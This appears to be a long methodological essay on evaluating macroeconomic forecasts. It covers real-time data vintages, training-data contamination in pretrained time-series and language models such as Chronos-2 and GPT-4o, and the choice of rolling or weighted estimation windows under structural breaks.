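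Besides genuine revisions, a data error may contribute to the large gaps. Mixed base years probably explain the very large revisions that Agyekum and Obese report for PCE inflation and GDP growth. If the same error is in the predictors, the real-time models were trained on some false rates of PCE inflation and GDP growth, while the revised-data models were not. This would fit the table, where the three models without GDP or PCE prices have almost no gap and the linear regression has the largest. A linear model multiplies a false rate by a coefficient, so an extreme value can move the forecast a long way, whereas a decision tree only sorts the value to one side of a threshold, which limits its effect.

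The same suspicion applies to the paper's most striking finding. Agyekum and Obese used SHAP values, which divide a forecast among its predictors, to measure how much each predictor moved the random forest's three-month forecasts.

| Predictor | Average effect, real-time data | Average effect, revised data |
|---|---|---|
| Current CPI inflation | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| PCE inflation | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Payroll growth | 0.33 | 0.21 |
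| GDP growth | 0.06 | 0.12 |

They infer that first-release PCE inflation is uninformative and that its importance on revised data comes largely from hindsight. Mixed base years are a simpler explanation, since a forest trained on partly false PCE rates would probably make little use of them. The two inflation measures also move closely together, so a forest can replace one with the other with little loss of accuracy. Their effects add up to 0.87 in real time and 1.00 on revised data, so the forest relied on inflation to a similar extent in both runs.

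That the data mix base years is still an inference, because the paper describes its real-time data in two ways. In one description, each observation has the value from its own first-release date, which would mix base years in a twelve-month growth rate. In the other, all the predictors for a month come from the day that month's CPI first appeared, which would avoid the mixing. The appendix lists test results and model settings but not the PCE series, so it can't show which description is correct. Recalculating each PCE growth rate from a single vintage and rerunning the models would settle the question.

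### When a revised-data exercise is good enough

Real-time data made almost no difference to the main result of one recent study. Ortiz and Rodrigo asked whether disagreement in the Federal Reserve's minutes improves forecasts of the whole distribution of US growth over the next four quarters. Their benchmark is a penalised regression on 123 FRED-MD series that forecasts 19 quantiles, or points of the distribution. They score its forecasts by quantile loss, which weights errors by the quantile and by whether the outcome falls above or below the forecast. At the 10th percentile, for example, an outcome one percentage point below the forecast counts nine times as much as one a percentage point above it.

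In one study of 70 forecasts for periods ending between late 2008 and early 2026, adding disagreement that did not show up in the vote lowered the loss by 4.1 percent overall and 5.6 percent in the centre of the distribution. The gain in the centre was unchanged when the benchmark used the data vintages available at each date. A smaller gain among the low quantiles, which appeared only when the benchmark also included financial conditions, also remained. The study's dated plan included the overall comparison and the low-quantile test, which makes it less likely that the researchers happened on a specification that works with both the original and the real-time data.

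The result is plausible because the minutes of old meetings do not change. Revised data improve only the 123 public series, which probably makes it harder for the minutes to add anything to the forecast. Using revised data generally matters less when it favours the benchmark and the new model still forecasts better.

A single late vintage is also adequate when agencies barely revise any of the series involved. This is nearly true of yearly CPI inflation, the unemployment rate and market interest rates, but not of GDP, the coincident index or anything estimated from them. The form of the variable matters too. Stark and Croushore cite work by Philip Howrey in which forecasts of the level of GNP were more sensitive to revisions than forecasts of its growth.

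The forecast horizon doesn't reliably indicate how much real-time data will change a comparison. Revisions to monthly growth partly cancel in six-month averages, and Stark and Croushore's inflation errors become less sensitive in percentage terms as the horizon lengthens. But the ranking of the leading index and the autoregression reverses at three and six months, not at one, and the gap for Agyekum and Obese's linear regression grows with the horizon. Comparisons are safest when the models use the same barely revised data, and riskiest when a model with heavily revised predictors is compared with a benchmark that doesn't use them.

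In the full-sample results for leading indicators, output gaps and inflation models, switching between revised and real-time data changed RMSFE ratios by up to about 0.2. A ratio of 0.95 that depends on revised GDP or an output gap therefore does not show that the model would have beaten its benchmark in real time. A ratio of 0.70 would be much less likely to rise above 1 with real-time data.

If vintages cover only part of the sample, a researcher can run the comparison on that part with both real-time and revised data and see how much the ratios differ. That part should be much longer than five years, because the difference in Stark and Croushore's output forecasts changed sign from one five-year period to the next.

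## Checking whether a pretrained model has already seen the data

The models compared so far learn only from the data that the researcher gives them at each forecast origin. The developers of a pretrained model, however, have already set its weights, the numbers that turn inputs into forecasts, by training it on a huge collection of series or text. Time-series foundation models, such as Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM-3, learn general patterns from many series and then forecast new ones without being re-estimated. Economists now also forecast with language models, which learn from text. Using an archived vintage controls what a researcher feeds into a pretrained model, but not what its developers trained it on.

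### Two leaks through the weights

Suppose a researcher gives a pretrained model the July 2025 vintage, with its three steady months of job growth, and asks it to forecast August's job gain. If the developers trained the model on a file downloaded in March 2026, information can leak in two ways.

That file contains the outcome itself, −70,000 for August. Carriero and colleagues call this exposure to data for months after the forecast origin temporal contamination. The file also contains the downward revisions to May and June, so the weights may reflect a slowdown that the July vintage doesn't show. Their term for this exposure to later revisions of earlier months is revision bias.

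Temporal contamination normally makes a model look more accurate than it is, but later revisions can raise or lower measured accuracy. Ahmed shows this in a small simulation where the revisions enter through the model's inputs instead of its weights. Revised inputs reduced an autoregression's average absolute error from 0.75 to 0.67 when it predicted figures as they stood 180 days after release, though that difference could be chance. When it predicted first releases, the error rose from 0.98 to 1.17 because the revisions had removed reporting errors that help predict the next first release.

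*Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites a review of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 time-series foundation models, of which only about 6 percent of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data. FRED-MD is an obvious candidate for inclusion in training data because it is free and popular.

### What language models recall

A simple way to test whether a language model has memorized past outcomes is to ask it for a past figure, giving only the name of the series and the date. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data end in October 2023. For dates before that cutoff, its answers missed the unemployment rate by an average of 0.03 percentage points and GDP growth by 0.15. For dates after it, the average errors were 0.26 points for unemployment and 0.95 for GDP growth.

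Telling the model to ignore later information did not help. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5 percent. It was right 97.6 percent of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0 percent for quarters after 2010. For quarters after its training data actually ended, accuracy was 40 percent. Their data stop in February 2025, which leaves about five such quarters, so the 40 percent may be two right answers out of five.

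Language models can also mix vintages. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked Anthropic's 2024 model Claude Sonnet 3.5 ten times for US GDP growth in each quarter. They then found the weighted average of the first release and the fully revised figure that best matched its answers for 1980 to 2019.

| Figure requested | Weight on first release | Weight on revised figure |
|---|---|---|
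| First release | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Fully revised | 0.41 | 0.59 |

Even when prompted for the first release, a language model puts about a third of the weight on a figure that nobody had at the time. This revision bias is measurable, and it means that a researcher can't recreate an old vintage by asking the model for it.

A model may score well on a recall test without remembering the data, by guessing from the date alone. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) therefore compared ordinary models with ChronoGPT, a family of small language models trained only on text from before fixed dates. They gave each model a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether the first release of GDP growth was above or below 2 percent. They scored the models by AUC, which takes every pair of one quarter above 2 percent and one below, and measures how often the model rates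 the first as more likely to be above. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, trained to the end of the previous year | 0.48 |
| ChronoGPT, trained to 2011 | 0.64 |
| ChronoGPT, trained to 2024 | 0.64 |
| Seven ordinary open models | 0.66 to 0.83 |

The version trained to 2011 scored about 0.6 on the quarters from 2012 onwards, which could not have been in its training data, so 0.5 is too low a baseline. Six of the seven ordinary models still beat the version trained to the end of the previous year after a correction for seven comparisons. None clearly beat the version trained to 2024. The ordinary models mostly separated strong years from weak ones. Too few years contained both strong and weak quarters to show whether the models could also separate quarters within a year.

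Arunkumar and colleagues then checked whether this memory improved forecasts. They had the models read Federal Reserve statements and minutes, and added the readings to a real-time model of current-quarter GDP growth. With readings from models trained on later data, the RMSFE ranged from 0.9 percent higher to 3.4 percent lower than with readings from the date-limited ChronoGPT. But with 150 forecasts of 50 quarters, reductions had to reach about 9 to 13 percent for the test to detect them reliably. The GDP model also forecast no better than the average of past growth rates, so it is poorly suited to measuring small gains. A forecast comparison that finds no advantage from contamination may therefore be too small to detect one, and asking the language model directly for past outcomes is a more sensitive check. However, Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a model that fails to recall a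 figure may still have seen it, because another prompt might bring it out.

### Scoring only periods after the training data end

If every scored period falls after the end of the training data, the model's weights can't contain the outcomes or any revisions published after the forecast origin. The researcher still has to supply archived vintages as inputs.

Prior exposure to the data can change how a model is judged. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) collected US inflation forecasts from ChatGPT in real time and found them largely inaccurate and out of date, although its forecasts for simulated past dates were about as accurate as existing benchmarks.

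Ebrahim and colleagues applied the same remedy to TimesFM-3, which Google released on 31 August 2026. The dated sources in its documented training data, Google searches and Wikipedia page views, end in 2022 and 2023. For 101 FRED-MD series, the researchers gave each method 240 months of data up to December 2024 and had it forecast the 18 months from January 2025 to June 2026. They scored the forecasts by mean absolute scaled error, which divides a method's average absolute error by that of a naive forecast over the earlier data. Lower scores are better.

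| Method | Mean across series | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.540 | 0.411 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.607 | 0.426 |

Automatic ARIMA, which selects a model that forecasts a series from its own past values and forecast errors, had a mean error 11 percent lower than TimesFM-3's. The medians are much closer because a few series raised TimesFM-3's mean. For example, TimesFM-3 forecast that the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates would go much further than they did. TimesFM-3 was significantly better than the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from a year earlier, but its differences from the other classical methods were not statistically significant.

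The test has one forecast origin, so all 101 series share the same 18 months of economic history and provide far fewer than 101 independent results. Making new forecasts every month would help only a little, because it would give 18 one-month forecasts for each series but only seven twelve-month forecasts, whose periods overlap heavily. Ebrahim and colleagues also used only series with complete data, which excluded the CPI, the unemployment rate and others with no value for October 2025.

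All the inputs came from the August 2026 vintage, so this exercise uses revised data. For example, the 2024 payroll figures include the benchmark revision of February 2026. Every method received the same revised inputs, which probably limits the effect of the revisions on the ranking. However, the error levels may differ from those a forecaster would have achieved in December 2024.

It is also hard to tell when a model's training data ends. TimesFM-3 came out two months after the test period ended, so the claim that it had not seen the outcomes rests on its developers' documentation. Two of the other models, Chronos-2 and TiRex, came out during the test period. Ebrahim and colleagues also scored only the months from November 2025 onwards, which left just eight. Automatic ARIMA still came first, at 0.722, and TimesFM-3 scored 0.857, ahead of only the naive benchmarks.

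Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that a small clean sample can miss even a large drop in accuracy. Some researchers are therefore wrong to take similar accuracy in a short clean period and a longer contaminated one as evidence that memory doesn't matter. If the clean period is long enough to be informative, it should provide the main result.

The safest version of this remedy is to record forecasts before the figures exist. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this with language models that can search for current information. Their estimates of March inflation clustered around 2.6 percent before the release and moved to the published 3.3 percent afterwards. With such models, a forecast recorded even a few hours after the release may just repeat the published figure.

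### Training on simulated series and archived vintages

Waiting for new data to test a pretrained model gives short samples. Testing it on past decades requires training data that could have existed at each forecast origin. Retraining a large model for every month would take too much computing, so Carriero and colleagues built a small one, MACROCAST, with about one million weights, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2. Its training has a general stage and a stage specific to each vintage.

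1. Generate about ten million artificial series from mathematical formulas, with trends, cycles, sudden jumps, spikes and swings around an average. No economic data enter at this stage.
2. Cut each series at a random point and train the model to forecast the rest from the first part. This takes about 28 hours on one graphics processor, and the researchers do it only once.
3. For each forecast origin, load that month's FRED-MD vintage and apply the transformation codes.
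4. Fit several standard models to the vintage: a factor model, a separate autoregression for each series, and vector autoregressions, which capture how each series responds to past values of the others.
5. Simulate artificial panels of 400 months from the fitted models. Add panels made by joining randomly chosen blocks of the vintage, each two to eight years long. This gives 2,100 panels.
6. Starting from the weights produced in step 2, continue training on random slices of these panels. This takes about nine minutes.
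7. Give the model the actual vintage and forecast each series up to twelve months ahead. Then return to step 3 for the next origin.

The simulated panels are needed because a single vintage has too little data to train a neural network. They are free of look-ahead bias only because the researchers fitted the underlying models to the right vintage. Fitting those models to today's file would have introduced later information into the simulations, even though every number in them was artificial.

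Carriero and colleagues tested MACROCAST on 123 series with monthly forecast origins from August 1999 to December 2024, leaving out forecasts for January to June 2020. They scored the forecasts against figures published about six months after each target month. The table gives the median RMSFE ratio to an AR(1) across the series.

| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
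| MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| Factor model | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |

For the typical series, MACROCAST's error is 3 percent lower than the AR(1)'s at one month and half a percent lower at twelve. It beats the AR(1) for about 86 percent of the series at one month and 75 percent at twelve. Its gains are much larger for payroll employment, where the ratio of its error to the AR(1)'s is 0.747 at one month and 0.900 at twelve, compared with 0.849 and 0.963 for Chronos-2.

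MACROCAST's lead over Chronos-2 for the typical series is only 0.006 at one month and 0.001 at twelve. Carriero and colleagues test each model only against the AR(1), so these gaps may be due to chance. Chronos-2 came out after the last origin and could have trained on any of the outcomes. If it benefited from them, MACROCAST's true lead is larger than the table shows. But MACROCAST also received fresh training on macroeconomic data at every origin, and Chronos-2 received none, so the comparison can't separate the effect of contamination from the effects of this extra training and the models' different designs.

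The results show that a model can avoid both leaks without losing accuracy on the typical series. Chronos-2 is also unlikely to have memorised the outcomes wholesale, because its errors would then be near zero, and its median ratio is 0.996. Memorisation could still contribute a few percent.

Contamination could matter most for housing. Chronos-2's median ratio for these series falls from 0.884 at one month to 0.762 at twelve, while MACROCAST's falls only from 0.959 to 0.921. Carriero and colleagues suggest that the larger models' broader training data may explain part of this advantage. Memorized outcomes could produce this pattern because they would help as much at twelve months as at one, but so could a real ability to predict slow housing cycles, which an AR(1) captures poorly. Once enough months have passed, comparing the two models on housing data published after Chronos-2's release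 would help distinguish these explanations.

Hindsight in the model's design remains, since researchers chose MACROCAST's architecture and the patterns in its artificial series in the 2020s.

### Adding the revision history to the inputs

Most foundation models receive one value per month, with no indication of whether it is a first release or has been revised many times. Ahmed proposes giving the model the latest value for each month along with the first archived value, the total revision so far, the time since publication and the number of published versions. In principle, the model could then learn to give less weight to a new and noisy figure.

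In the proposed system, VINTAGE-TS, Chronos-2 makes a forecast with its weights unchanged. A small regression then adjusts the forecast and predicts both the first release and the value 180 days later. Ahmed would run the system with and without the revision history to isolate its benefit.

Ahmed has not yet run VINTAGE-TS on real data or with Chronos-2. In simulations with a simple linear model, adding the revision history raised the average absolute error for the 180-day value from 1.01 to 1.23, probably because the model had too many inputs for so few observations. A model that explicitly described how reporting errors fade over time had a lower error of 0.92.

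Even if the revision history proves useful, it can't remove what Chronos-2 has already learned. Ahmed therefore recommends recording the exact model version and what is known about its training data, and treating any test on past data as exploratory until someone has checked whether the test data overlap with the training data.

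## Choosing the length of a rolling window

Most forecasting models are not pretrained, so the researcher has to decide how many past observations to estimate them on. In the ten-observation example, a short window improved the forecasts when the jump lasted and worsened them when it reversed. If the size and date of a lasting change are known, the researcher can calculate the best window length with simple algebra.

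### The trade-off in the simplest case

Suppose a monthly growth rate equals a long-run average plus noise that is independent from month to month and has variance σ². The long-run average changed by δ m months ago and has not changed since. A forecaster predicts next month's growth with the plain average of the last R observations, where R is at least m.

Next month's noise adds σ² to the mean squared error whatever the forecaster does. The avoidable part of the error has two sources. Of the R observations, R − m come from before the change, and they pull the forecast towards the old level by δ(1 − m/R). The noise in the R observations also doesn't cancel completely, which leaves a variance of σ²/R. Together:

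avoidable squared error = δ²(1 − m/R)² + σ²/R.

A longer window raises the first term and lowers the second. To find the minimum, write x for 1/R, so that the error becomes δ²(1 − mx)² + σ²x. Its slope is −2mδ²(1 − mx) + σ², which is zero when 1 − mx = σ²/(2mδ²). Solving for R gives the best window:

R* = m / (1 − σ²/(2mδ²)).

The formula holds if 2mδ² exceeds σ². Otherwise the error keeps falling as the window grows, so the forecaster should use all the data. The same applies if R* is longer than the available sample. *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2013) derives the same rule.

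The table gives the avoidable error when σ = 1 and the change happened 24 months ago.

| Window, months | Change of 0.2 | Change of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 26 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| 50 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| 120 | 0.034 | 0.168 |
| 600 | 0.039 | 0.232 |

For a change of 0.2, R* is about 50 months, so more than half of the best window comes from before the change. Those older observations add some bias, but they reduce the error from noise by more. Even a 600-month window, with 96 percent of its data from before the change, gives a smaller error than a window of only the 24 months since the change. For a change of 0.5, R* is about 26 months, so the best window includes only about two older observations. Some data from before a change usually help, but the best amount shrinks quickly as the change gets larger.

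The best window also depends on how long ago the change happened. After a change of 0.2, the forecaster should use all the data for the first 12 months. R* then falls, reaches its minimum of 50 months when the change is 25 months old, and rises again as new observations accumulate. The minimum is 2σ²/δ², so for a change of 0.5 it is 8 months.

These differences look large because the table leaves out the unavoidable error of 1. When that error is included, the RMSFE for a change of 0.2 is only 0.5 percent higher with 24 months than with 50. That is about the size of MACROCAST's lead over Chronos-2 at one month, so even a modest error in window length can matter when comparing two models with similar accuracy. For a change of 0.5, using 600 months instead of 26 raises the RMSFE by 9 percent.

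Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, extend the argument to regressions. In a regression with k coefficients, pre-break data make up roughly kσ²/(2mδ²) of the best window, where δ is now the amount by which the break shifts the forecast. With δ = 0.5, that share rises from 8 percent of a 26-month window with one coefficient to 83 percent of a 144-month window with ten, because each extra coefficient adds estimation noise. Comparing two models on the same short window can therefore handicap the larger one.

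Old data are also less useful if they are noisier. In the example with one coefficient and δ = 0.5, the best window would contain only data from after the break if the noise variance were at least twice as high before the break as after it.

### When the date and size of the break are unknown

Forecasters rarely know when a relation changed or by how much. One solution is to estimate the date with a statistical test and the size of the change from the data on either side, then put both into the formula. Pesaran and Timmermann call this the trade-off method. They also consider simply using only the data after the estimated break, and two approaches that need no break date.

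One of these is cross-validation, which chooses the window whose forecasts were most accurate in the recent past. With 100 observations and the settings in their simulations, it works as follows.

1. Reserve the last 25 observations as trial outcomes.
2. Choose a starting point, such as observation 40. Estimate the model on observations 40 to 75 and forecast observation 76. Then estimate it on 40 to 76 and forecast 77, and continue up to observation 100.
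3. Average the 25 squared errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every starting point from 1 to 65. Later starting points would leave too few observations for the first trial forecast.
5. Take the starting point with the smallest average, re-estimate the model from there to observation 100, and forecast observation 101.

The other approach is to average forecasts from windows of different lengths instead of choosing one length. The forecaster estimates the model from every starting point that leaves a minimum number of observations and makes a forecast from each estimate. The average can weight the forecasts equally or give more weight to starting points with smaller trial errors.

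Pesaran and Timmermann tested the methods on 5,000 simulated samples for each of several kinds of break. The model predicts a series from its own last value and the last value of one other variable. For samples of 100 observations, the table shows each method's RMSFE divided by that of an expanding window, converted from the reported mean squared errors.

| Change in the simulated series | After estimated break | Trade-off method | Cross-validation | Equal-weight average |
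|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Coefficient on own past falls from 0.9 to 0.7, observation 50 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| The same, observation 75 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Coefficient on other variable rises from 1 to 1.5, observation 50 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Coefficient on other variable rises from 1 to 2, observation 50 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
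| Noise becomes four times as large, observation 50 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The trade-off method usually does slightly worse than discarding everything before the estimated break, although in theory keeping some older data should help. Errors in estimating the date and size of the break cancel out this gain. The test also tends to date late breaks too early. For the larger breaks at observation 75, the average estimated date was observation 62, so the supposed post-break window already contained pre-break data.

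Cross-validation does worst when the break is late. Its window can start no later than observation 65, so it must include at least 36 observations, but only 25 have arrived since the break. Reserving fewer trial outcomes would allow shorter windows but make the choice noisier. Averaging is among the best methods for the small break, which is hard to detect, but not for the large one.

No method is the most accurate in every case, but all of them lose little accuracy when there is no break. The large gains are partly due to the size of the simulated breaks, so they are a poor guide to the gains a forecaster can expect with real data.

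Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, choose the longest window that the recent data do not contradict. They estimate the model on a long window and on each shorter window within it, then compare how well both estimates fit the shorter window. If the long-window estimate fits worse by more than a threshold, they reject the long window. They set the threshold by resampling the data in the shorter window to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. The method performed well on simulated and actual financial losses. Banking rules for risk forecasts require at least 250 observations, which is one year of daily prices but more than twenty years of monthly data, so the method may have fewer window lengths to choose from in macroeconomics.

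### Gradual change

A relation may also drift instead of breaking. Suppose the average growth rate rises steadily by g per month. An average of the last R months then describes the economy about R/2 months ago, so the avoidable error is roughly (gR/2)² + σ²/R. This error is smallest when R³ = 2σ²/g². With σ = 1 and a total rise of 1 over 600 months, the best window is about 90 months.

*Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters* (Inoue, Jin and Rossi, 2014) proves a general version of this result for coefficients that change smoothly. The best window grows in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the number of observations, so doubling T lengthens the window by 59 percent. This assumes that the coefficients change by the same total amount over the longer sample, in smaller steps. If the sample grows only because time passes and the monthly drift stays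 the same, the window given by the formula above does not change.

The rule does not give the window length, because that depends on how fast the coefficients drift, which is unknown. Inoue and colleagues therefore estimate the current coefficients and look for a window that produces similar estimates.

1. Test whether the coefficients are constant. If the test finds no change, use all the data.
2. Otherwise, choose a first, trial window by cross-validation.
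3. On the trial window, estimate a regression in which every coefficient follows a straight line over time. The end of each line is an estimate of that coefficient today.
4. Make a reference forecast from these current coefficients.
5. Estimate the ordinary regression, with constant coefficients, on every window in a chosen range. With 200 observations, one of their ranges runs from about 51 to 137.
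6. Use the window whose forecast is closest to the reference forecast.

If some windows give forecasts above the reference and others below it, the selected window's forecast will nearly equal the reference, so the method's accuracy depends mostly on the straight lines in step 3. The method also chooses one window for all the coefficients, even if some drift and others stay fixed. Inoue and colleagues expect the method to work less well with many predictors.

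They compared the method with a fixed 40-quarter window, using quarterly US data to forecast 1984 to 2014. It often improved one-quarter forecasts of output growth, reducing RMSFE by 1.3 to 7.7 percent, but hardly ever improved those of inflation. Their tests suggest this is because the coefficients in the output models changed over time, while those in the inflation models appeared stable. The method did less well from late 2007 to mid-2009, which they attribute to an outlier. They took the data from FRED and mention no vintages, so they appear to have used revised data. Even so, these gains are a more realistic guide than those in the simulations.

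### Windows for factor models

Factor models complicate the choice because the window affects the predictors as well as the coefficients. Shortening the window makes the factors noisier because the researcher extracts them from fewer months of data. If the series' loadings on the factors have changed, a longer window mixes old loadings with new ones.

*Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) adapts the method of Inoue and colleagues to this case. A factor-augmented regression (FAR) includes estimated factors among its predictors.

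1. Choose a trial window by cross-validation and extract the factors from it.
2. Regress each series on the factors, letting its loadings follow straight lines over time, to estimate the loadings at the end of the sample.
3. Use these loadings to re-estimate the latest value of the factors.
4. Regress the target on the factors, again with coefficients that follow straight lines, and make a reference forecast from the latest coefficients and factors.
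5. For each candidate window, extract the factors again from that window alone, estimate an ordinary regression and make a forecast.
6. Use the window whose forecast is closest to the reference forecast.

Djogbenou compared the method with the original, which treats the estimated factors as observed data. The table gives RMSFEs divided by that of a model estimated on the full sample, for 100 series and 500 periods. The last row is for a window chosen using the true coefficients and factors, which no forecaster would know.

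| Method | No change | One break | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors treated as observed | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Djogbenou's method | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Window chosen from the true values | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

Across the sample sizes Djogbenou tried, the new method's ratio was 1.00 to 1.04 when nothing changed and about 0.44 to 0.60 when something did. Allowing for the estimation of the factors clearly helps in these simulations, but the simulated changes are very large. With a single break, the coefficient on the factor triples and the constant rises from 1 to 5. Djogbenou reports no results for actual data. The method's theory also requires the window to be short relative to the number of series, which suggests windows well under ten years for FRED-MD's 126 series.

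### Combining forecasts and weighting observations

A rolling window gives equal weight to every observation inside it and no weight to older ones. Even with the best window length, this weighting is not necessarily the best use of the data.

Clark and McCracken (2004), in *Improving Forecast Accuracy by Combining Recursive and Rolling Forecasts*, consider mixing a rolling and an expanding forecast after a single break. They allow the length of the rolling window and the weights in the mixture to vary together. The best combination turns out to be simple: one forecast from all the data and one from only the data after the break. For a shifted average, the weight on the forecast from all the data is

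1 / (1 + T(δ/σ)²b(1 − b)),

where T is the number of observations and b is the share from before the break. With 600 months of data, a break 24 months ago and δ = 0.2, the weight is 0.52. With δ = 0.5 it falls to 0.15, because the older data are further from the new average.

Pesaran and colleagues choose a weight for each observation. After one break, the best weights are equal for all observations before the break, and higher but again equal for all observations after it. When the break shifts the average, these weights give the same forecast as Clark and McCracken's mixture. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, also use all the data, with weights that differ across the intervals between breaks.

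When a series has two breaks, the newest data should not always get the most weight. In an example from Pesaran and colleagues, the average was 0.5 standard deviations below its current level in the first 30 of 100 periods and 1.5 above it in the next 30. The best weights are then about 20 percent higher on each of the oldest observations than on each of the newest, because the low early values offset the high middle ones. A rolling window cannot give the oldest data more weight than the newest, since it always discards the oldest first.

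Calculating these weights requires the date and size of each break. Exponential smoothing requires neither, because it multiplies an observation's weight by a constant γ for each month of age. With γ = 0.97, each observation counts 3 percent less than one that is a month newer, and the forecast has about as much noise as a plain average of 66 months.

Pesaran and colleagues also derive weights for a forecaster who thinks a break is equally likely to have happened at any date. For large samples, the weight on observation t is proportional to −log(1 − t/T), with a separate value for the last observation. When the forecast is a plain average of past observations, using these weights is almost the same as averaging the forecasts from every possible window, since the newest observation is in all the windows and the oldest is in only one.

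The next table shows the avoidable squared error for each method, applied to the shifted average with 600 months of data, σ = 1 and a change 24 months ago.

| Method | Change of 0.2 | Change of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only data since the change | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| All data | 0.039 | 0.232 |
| Best single window | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Average over all windows | 0.031 | 0.176 |
| Exponential smoothing, γ = 0.97 | 0.024 | 0.073 |
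| Best mixture of all data and data since the change | 0.021 | 0.036 |

The best mixture beats the best window for both sizes of change, but it requires the same facts, which the forecaster doesn't know. For the small change, exponential smoothing also beats the best window, without using the date of the break. For the large change, it gives old data too much weight. Making the weights decline faster, with γ at about 0.94, would lower its error to 0.044, so the forecaster still has to choose a rate. Averaging over all windows matches the best window for the small change but does badly for the large one, because most of the 600 windows are far too long.

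Knowing the date of a break accurately generally matters more than knowing its size accurately. Pesaran and colleagues show that, in large samples, uncertainty about the size of a break has much less effect on the best weights than uncertainty about its date. In Clark and McCracken's simulations, forecasts using the true date and an estimated size were about as accurate as those using the true values of both.

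Clark and McCracken also test a more cautious mixture, which uses a standard Bayesian formula to pull the coefficients from the recent window towards those from all the data. When the relation was stable, its mean squared error was at most 0.3 percent higher than that of an expanding window. When there was a break, it always did at least as well as the expanding window and often captured most of the available gain. In the abstract of the published version (2009), Clark and McCracken conclude that combination often improves on both expanding and fixed-length rolling windows.

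Pesaran and colleagues compared methods on actual data by forecasting GDP growth in nine industrial countries from 1994 to 2009, using the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Methods that relied on estimated break dates did poorly. The weights for an unknown break date gave the largest improvement over equal weights, and that improvement was statistically significant.

### The case against rolling windows

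If a relation has not changed, a rolling window throws away useful data. Estimating k coefficients from R observations then adds roughly kσ²/R to the mean squared forecast error. With ten coefficients, cutting the sample from 600 months to 60 raises this term from 0.017σ² to 0.167σ², which increases the RMSFE by about 7 percent. In one of Clark and McCracken's simulations of a stable relation, a window of 20 observations produced a mean squared error 20 percent higher than an expanding window, so its RMSFE was about 10 percent higher.

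In an equally weighted window, the coefficients can also jump when an extreme month such as April 2020 drops out, even if the latest data are unremarkable. Weights that decline with age avoid this because each observation has almost no weight by the time it leaves the window.

A rolling window is also an indirect way to allow for change, as it doesn't say which coefficients move or how fast. The alternative is to put the change into the model. For example, suppose the average growth rate moves by a small random amount each month. Pesaran and colleagues show that, in a long sample, the best forecast is then exponential smoothing. The forecaster updates it with a single calculation:

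new forecast = old forecast + (1 − γ) × latest forecast error.

The size of the monthly movements relative to the noise determines the rate γ, which the forecaster can estimate from the data. A value of 0.97 corresponds to movements with a standard deviation about 3 percent of that of the noise. In a regression, the Kalman filter can let each coefficient change at its own speed, so it can adapt to changes in unstable coefficients and still use the whole sample to estimate stable ones.

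The drawback is that the model of change may be wrong. A filter designed for small monthly movements adjusts slowly to a sudden break, as the result for a change of 0.5 shows, and each extra speed of change is another quantity to estimate. A rolling window doesn't require a model of change and is easy to reproduce. It is most attractive for small models with long samples and relations that clearly move. Rolling windows are more common in finance, while macroeconomists more often use expanding windows. Clark and McCracken suggest that this may be because samples in finance are often much longer.

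### Choosing the window without hindsight

Suppose a researcher simulates forecasts for 2000 to 2024 with windows of 60, 120, 180 and 240 months and reports the results for the window with the lowest RMSFE. The researcher has then used outcomes up to 2024 to choose the window for the January 2001 forecast. This is look-ahead bias even if every forecast uses the right data vintage, because nobody in 2001 could have known which window would have the lowest RMSFE over the full period.

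The bias exists even if the windows are equally good. If ten windows all have a true RMSFE ratio of 1.00, and chance moves each measured ratio independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the lowest of the ten will be about 0.97 on average. The real effect is usually smaller because forecasts from similar windows have similar errors, but a 3 percent gain is as large as many published gains.

If there was a break, searching for the best window also favors a length that happens to suit the date of the break. In one of Clark and McCracken's simulations, a window of 20 observations lowered the mean squared error by 5.5 percent relative to an expanding window when the break came 20 periods before the first forecast, but raised it by 1.1 percent when the break came 40 periods before. A researcher who picks the window after seeing the forecast errors is in effect using information about when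 the break happened.

The comparison is also unfair if the researcher searches for the best window for a new model but uses a standard window for the benchmark. Searching for both removes that advantage, but both sets of errors are then smaller than a forecaster could have achieved.

Researchers can avoid the problem by repeating cross-validation inside each vintage, under the same rule for usable outcomes as any other tuning. For a twelve-month forecast, the newest trial forecast starts a year before the latest available figure. The chosen window length therefore reacts slowly to a recent break, a limitation that forecasters would also have faced at the time.

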